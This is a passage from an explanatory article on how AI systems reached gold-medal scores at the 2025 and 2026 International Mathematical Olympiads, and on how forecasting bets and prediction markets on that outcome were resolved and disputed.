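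### Problem 6 and the easy five

Christiano separately predicted that an AI had less than a 4% chance of solving an Olympiad's hardest problem. Under his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was number 6, a combinatorics problem that neither system solved, so this prediction held for the whole period. He deserves only modest credit, because most forecasters would have expected the same. His forecast gave this outcome about 1.4 times the probability that a 30% forecast would have (0.96/0.70).

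Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one bare square in every row and column. The naive answer is 4,048. Arrangements with far fewer tiles exist, but Epoch AI found no language model that had reached the right number, let alone proved it. Wei said he doubted he could solve the problem even with months to think and a big hint. OpenAI used a lot of computing power on it, and its model returned "no answer". Brown considered this progress because mathematicians had complained to him that earlier models produced convincing but false proofs.

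The other five problems were unusually easy as a set. Epoch AI used the difficulty ratings of Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He rated problems 1 to 6 at 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one other year since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that time were rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". The results therefore don't show whether the new models could solve a problem rated 35 or 40.

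Epoch AI also argued that models could already solve problems at this level. In May 2025, Google had reported that Deep Think solved a USAMO problem rated 30. The publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 of the 2025 IMO in at least one of four tries and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. Problem 3 gives a divisibility condition that holds for all positive integers. Substituting primes is an obvious step that quickly gives most of what the proof needs, and both companies' models did this.

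In 2024 AlphaProof solved a problem with a difficulty rating of 40 and failed on one rated 35. A system that could solve everything rated up to 30 and nothing harder would have missed both and scored at most 28 points, one short of gold. The same system would have won gold in 2025. It could therefore have lost the bet in 2024 and won it in 2025 without any change in ability, though nobody knows whether the new models had that ceiling.

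However, the students had the same easy problems, and their scores raised the gold threshold to 35, the highest since the bet began. An easier exam therefore doesn't necessarily make gold easier for a machine to win. Gold in such a year depends more on solving moderate problems without mistakes than on finding the unusual ideas needed in a year with several hard problems. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had called medals a "fickle metric" for this reason.

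Epoch AI was most impressed by the models' reliability. The models submitted one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. If a system's chances on the five problems are equal and independent, it needs about an 87% chance on each to have a 50% chance of getting all five right.

### Language models without formal proofs

The result is more informative than the ratings suggest because the winning systems were language models that wrote ordinary prose. They had no checker like AlphaProof's to reject invalid steps, and developers could not simply run a program to decide which training attempts to reward. Both companies overcame this well enough to produce five clean proofs. The same difficulty affects many tasks outside mathematics where experts can recognise good work but no program can check it.

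On the market page, Christiano explained that his main worry had been a more traditional theorem prover winning gold, probably in a year when the threshold was 28 or lower. He thought such a system might manage geometry, certain kinds of equation, and the two easiest problems, which would be enough for gold in perhaps 10 to 20% of years. Instead, language models won gold in a year when the threshold was 35. He had also thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard and unusual combinatorics problems, and he was right about that. Opinion inside OpenAI was also divided. About two months before the contest, one of Brown's colleagues said he would gladly take two-to-one odds against gold.

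It is harder to establish how general the methods were. OpenAI's researchers say that nothing in their system was specific to the IMO, and that they chose techniques they could use elsewhere. Google had prepared more for the contest itself, but Luong said in Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) that the model was "very close to the main Gemini model" that Google already offered. Outsiders could not test either claim in July, because neither company had released its model. Some critics also pointed out that mathematics is a favourable case, since a program could in principle check every proof after translating it into a formal language. Success there is weaker evidence about tasks with no clear standard of correctness.

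### From the Olympiad to research

In July 2025, several mathematicians doubted that winning gold showed much about AI's ability to do research mathematics. Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. He called it an open question whether machines would progress from high-school techniques to problems that require a deep understanding of modern research. Daniel Litt, whose remarks Willison (2025) reproduced, found the result immensely impressive but wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly in sight. He noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles, but said researchers might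 soon overcome some or all of them.

OpenAI's team broadly agreed. Wei estimated that a piece of research takes about 1,500 hours, a thousand times as long as an Olympiad problem. He thought the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions including the Riemann hypothesis, were "still very far away".

Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found it working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked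 every step. Their checks followed four questions that Buzzard had posted eight days before the release, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Litt was right that a gold medal did not make such a proof clearly foreseeable. In November 2026, a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The gap between contest problems and research was real, but closing it took far less time than the difference in working hours had suggested.

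But the proof was not the autonomous research that Litt had in mind. Marcus (2026) stressed in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that nobody had simply typed in the problem and received a proof. Other AI results needed much less guidance. Torres cites a report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt.

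## How the markets resolved and what was disputed

Chen's market resolved YES in 2025, after Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold. Under Chen's rule, one confirmation was enough. The archived copies of the market page predate the ruling, so they don't show its date or Christiano's wording. They also contain no verdict from Yudkowsky.

Readers of Christiano's original post disagreed at first about what OpenAI's announcement had settled. One thought the result came close to a win for Yudkowsky but did not yet meet the standards of the bet, while another thought it already satisfied Yudkowsky's phrase about technical capability. Mowshowitz called the outcome "not super clear cut", because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither winning system did. That affects how far Christiano should change his mind, since he had promised a smaller update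 for a gold without the hardest problem. It does not cast doubt on the ruling, because Christiano had given the two predictions separate probabilities and Chen's market covered only the medal.

### The cancelled cash version

Several archived copies of the page carry a banner with the words "resolved Dec 9" and "N/A" (cancelled). The banner almost certainly belongs to a second version of the question, which Manifold ran for a while as a sweepstakes with cash prizes. When a trader asked why the sweepstakes version had closed, the reply on the market page was that the criteria were "not really good enough" and that the question "was sweepified in haste". Manifold planned to try a more robust version.

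The dates support this reading. The banner already appears on a copy of the market page from January 2025, so the cancellation happened on 9 December 2024. Play-money traders were still buying and selling in July 2025. Manifold had therefore decided that the terms were too vague for cash prizes, but it let play-money trading continue on the same terms.

### Before the Olympiad or by the end of the year

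The deadline was the vaguest term. Christiano's summary specified an AI made before the IMO, while Yudkowsky had written of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Solutions to the problems appear online within about a day of the contest, so a model trained that autumn could have learned them. One trader on the Manifold market page imagined a company releasing a model in October and wrongly stating that its training data ended in May. Christiano's deadline excluded such a model, but Yudkowsky's would have required someone to judge whether it could have solved the problems without having seen them.

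Chen chose the later date and added "by the end of 2025" to the title in July 2024. A trader named Mikhail Doroshenko objected that the description still referred to an AI made before the IMO. Doroshenko thought Chen had written that sentence, but Chen replied on the market page that Christiano had. Chen thought Yudkowsky had started with the same deadline as Christiano and moved it to the end of the year after noticing the open-source rule, and that Christiano's summary didn't reflect the change. Chen would keep the end of 2025 as the deadline unless Yudkowsky objected.

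This made the complaint that the market favoured YES more serious, because either man could settle it alone and one had written down a looser condition than the other. Traders kept asking Chen about awkward cases, such as what would happen if most people agreed that an AI had won gold but nobody knew how long it had run and neither man commented. Chen said he would be very surprised if they stayed silent, and that in a doubtful case it might be best to wait for more information before ruling. Another trader asked about a statement in December that the top laboratories probably had the ability but that the systems they had shown might have trained on the problems.

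Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only the 2025 contest, was less open to this argument. Its creator, the user jack, barred any AI with prior access to the problems and set the one-month reporting deadline partly to reduce the chance that a model would accidentally train on the solutions.

Christiano addressed the deadline in July 2025, in the comment listing his other conditions. He admitted that he had once used the phrase "end of 2025" early in the conversation, but when he defined the bet, he took the deadline from the Grand Challenge, and Yudkowsky never corrected him. He would have accepted a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year, although he found it messier, and would have given it a 10% probability instead of 8%. He wrote that a version allowing an attempt on any past Olympiad at any time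 was "obviously not what we had in mind", and he would have given it a much higher probability.

Christiano commented on the market page about the possibility that Yudkowsky would claim victory based on a late attempt: "I don't love it but it's not crazy." In that case, the two would have been predicting different events, and the market would probably resolve YES anyway. The stakes were small for the two men. Assuming Yudkowsky's 16% applied to the looser version, a late win would have earned him log₂(0.16/0.10) ≈ 0.68 bit instead of 1 bit. For a trader, whether a late attempt counted could determine whether a share paid Ṁ1 or nothing.

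Both companies ran their models within days of the contest, so nobody had to settle the point. The question of a late attempt arose in another Manifold market, *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?*. Its creator, Jacob Pfau, accepted any language model that the public could query, with any supporting software, as long as it had no internet search and finished all six problems in less than nine hours. He also accepted attempts on an earlier Olympiad if the developers said the problems were not in the training data. Around the start of December 2025, traders pointed to a result on the 2025 problems by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. One argued that the main training had ended before the contest and that DeepSeek would obviously not have trained on problems when it was advertising its results on them. Pfau thought the result very likely counted, unless DeepSeek had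 generated practice questions from the 2025 paper. The price at the time was 91%. Traders in Chen's market, which had far more mana at stake, would probably have had the same argument without the July results.

### Lovre's market and the Huang–Yang pipeline

The user Lovre opened a small market, with 35 traders, on whether a model already available to the public could have won gold. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required credible evidence that people outside the laboratory had run the model and produced the solutions. Outside safety testers counted as members of the public, but Google's own staff running AlphaProof did not. Lovre planned to follow the ruling on Chen's market where possible, but that ruling did not help because the systems that won gold in July were unreleased.

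Lovre resolved the market NO on 29 July, noting that no public model had come close to gold in tests by MathArena, a project that runs models on new contests. A trader objected that two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, had just reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was on sale before the contest, had solved five problems correctly. He also suggested waiting, since similar results might follow.

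Huang and Yang had not changed the model. They had built a pipeline, a fixed sequence of prompts, around it. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) on reasoning about one query, and according to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* it nearly always used them all on its first draft. The pipeline works around this limit as follows:

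1. The model writes a draft, under instructions to put rigour first and to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. A second query asks it to review and improve the draft, which gives it a fresh allowance of tokens.
3. The same model, now instructed to act as an examiner, lists every critical error and every gap in the justification.
4. An optional review removes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
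5. The model revises the proof, and the examination starts again.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the examination five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly until it produced an accepted solution.

Lovre objected that the researchers had given the model hints and had sampled one of the solutions 20 times. He argued that people who know the answers can steer a model towards them without noticing. He added, only partly in jest, that he could solve all six problems with a prompt that contained the solutions and asked the model to repeat them.

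The hints were a good reason to reject the result as it then stood. They applied to problems 1 and 2, and without those two problems the pipeline had three solutions, worth 21 points, when gold required 35. The repeated sampling is less of a problem, because the pipeline used the model's own checks to select a proof. If Huang and Yang had chosen the correct proof themselves, that objection would be much stronger.

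A later version of the paper weakened the case for NO. Huang and Yang deleted the two hints, left the code otherwise unchanged, and obtained correct solutions to both problems using more computation. They also report that they had been using the examiner since well before the contest, so knowledge of the 2025 solutions cannot explain its original design. Lovre's ruling was reasonable on the evidence available on 29 July, but hasty. His terms set no deadline for producing the solutions, so he should have waited, as one trader advised.

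Traders in a similar market, Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, also pointed out that the model was public before the contest but the pipeline was not. One trader, who acknowledged a stake in the outcome, argued that this much added software should disqualify the result unless someone had announced it beforehand. He also saw no mention of time limits. Pfau's terms expressly allowed such software, so a trader could consistently accept the pipeline in Pfau's market and reject it in this one.

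Lovre said that if the exact same strategy, with the same models, won gold or came close on the 2026 problems, he would admit his error and refund every YES bettor twice what they would have won. He considered this "extraordinarily unlikely". Nobody seems to have published a test of this. High scores by newer models in 2026 would not meet his condition, because it concerned the 2025 models.

The nearest substitute is MathArena's run on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students that also requires full proofs. The contest took place after Huang and Yang had released their code, so they could not have fitted the prompts to its problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd. This is good evidence that the pipeline does more than pass on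 its designers' knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the 2026 Olympiad, because the university contest was much easier for the model even without the pipeline.

### Contracts that depended on outside prizes

The real-money exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi did not leave the resolution to a user. Polymarket's 2025 contract was to pay if "any AI gets a gold medal" by 31 December, but it named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as its resolution sources. The trading firm XTX Markets set up the AIMO Prize as a $10 million fund. According to the Oxford Mathematical Institute, its $5 million grand prize goes to the first publicly shared model capable of IMO gold.

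Neither OpenAI nor Google had shared its winning model publicly, so their results could not earn that prize. They did not meet the Grand Challenge either. On the day of Google's announcement, Thaman (2025) pointed out in *gdm claims gold medal*, a thread on the challenge's forum, that the model was proprietary. Others noted that it had not used Lean. One participant wanted the committee to relax both rules because IMO markers had checked the proofs. Thaman answered that nobody could waive agreed criteria afterwards, and Kevin Buzzard wrote that the intent had "absolutely" been to require theorem provers and open-source methods. Another participant described the challenge as "sort of dead", which would make it a poor source for any contract that needed an announcement.

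The 2025 contract attracted about $1 million in trades from 929 traders. The last trades listed by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, were at 99.9 cents for NO, months after two AI systems had reached the gold threshold. At that price, buyers must have been nearly certain that the contract would resolve NO.

According to the summary in Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, the market would resolve YES if an AI won gold before 2026, with the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets verifying the outcome. The formal terms, in Kalshi's *IMOAI*, were narrower, paying only if someone won the Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize itself.

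In spring 2025, a YES contract on Kalshi cost about 30 cents. A trader in jack's market noticed that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another guessed, almost correctly, that the real-money markets required an open-source AI. If both prices were fair, they implied only about a 43% chance (0.30/0.70) that the official sources would confirm a gold medal after an AI won one.

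Metaculus had a similar restriction, since its question asks when an open-source AI will win gold. The question stayed open after the 2025 results, with an estimate of 15 August 2026. However, a post that Mowshowitz reproduces gave July 2025 as the "final result" of years of crowd forecasts about AI gold.

The table compares the terms and rulings. Where the ruling is unconfirmed, the last column gives the outcome that the terms or final trades suggest.

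| Question | What had to happen | Who or what decided | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's market | An AI wins gold at an Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Christiano or Yudkowsky | YES |
| jack's market | Gold on the 2025 problems under the students' time limits, reported within a month | Reliable publications | Unconfirmed; the July results point to YES |
| Lovre's market | A model that some outsiders could use before the 2025 contest wins gold on it | Lovre, following Chen's market where possible | NO, 29 July 2025 |
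| Pfau's market | A publicly available language model reaches gold before 2026 | Pfau | Unconfirmed; 91% in December 2025 |
| Polymarket, 2025 | "Any AI gets a gold medal" by 31 December | IMO Grand Challenge and AIMO Prize | Unconfirmed; final trades point to NO |
| Kalshi | Someone wins the Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize before 2026 | Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | Unconfirmed; the terms point to NO |
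| Metaculus | An open-source AI wins gold | Metaculus | Still open after the 2025 results |

Another small market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, had separate options for different school olympiads. Its creator resolved the mathematics option YES while the physics, chemistry and biology options were still trading.

### Polymarket's 2026 contract

Polymarket opened a new contract for 2026 and named the same two sources. In June, a month before the Olympiad, YES traded at about 82 cents, according to Struct. After the 2025 results, few traders probably doubted that some AI would score high enough. But a YES share pays only if an AI reaches gold and a named source confirms it, so its fair price is the probability of gold multiplied by the probability of confirmation given gold. If traders thought gold 98% likely, a price of 82 cents implies about an 84% chance of confirmation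 given gold.

The price collapsed after AI systems reached gold. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* reports that models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu received perfect scores of 42 from official IMO graders in July 2026, and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic got the same score in analysts' tests. The page nevertheless showed YES at between 15% and 22% in August. With the scores known, almost all the remaining doubt was about confirmation, so the price did not measure the probability that an AI could win gold.

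Both prices are rough, because the contract had drawn only about $10,000 in trades by August, and many of the June trades were for $10 or less. Still, the June buyers had the 2025 contract as a precedent. It used the same sources, and its YES shares fell to a tenth of a cent after two AI systems reached the gold threshold. The June buyers paid far too much at 82 cents, unless they expected someone to win the AIMO grand prize by December.
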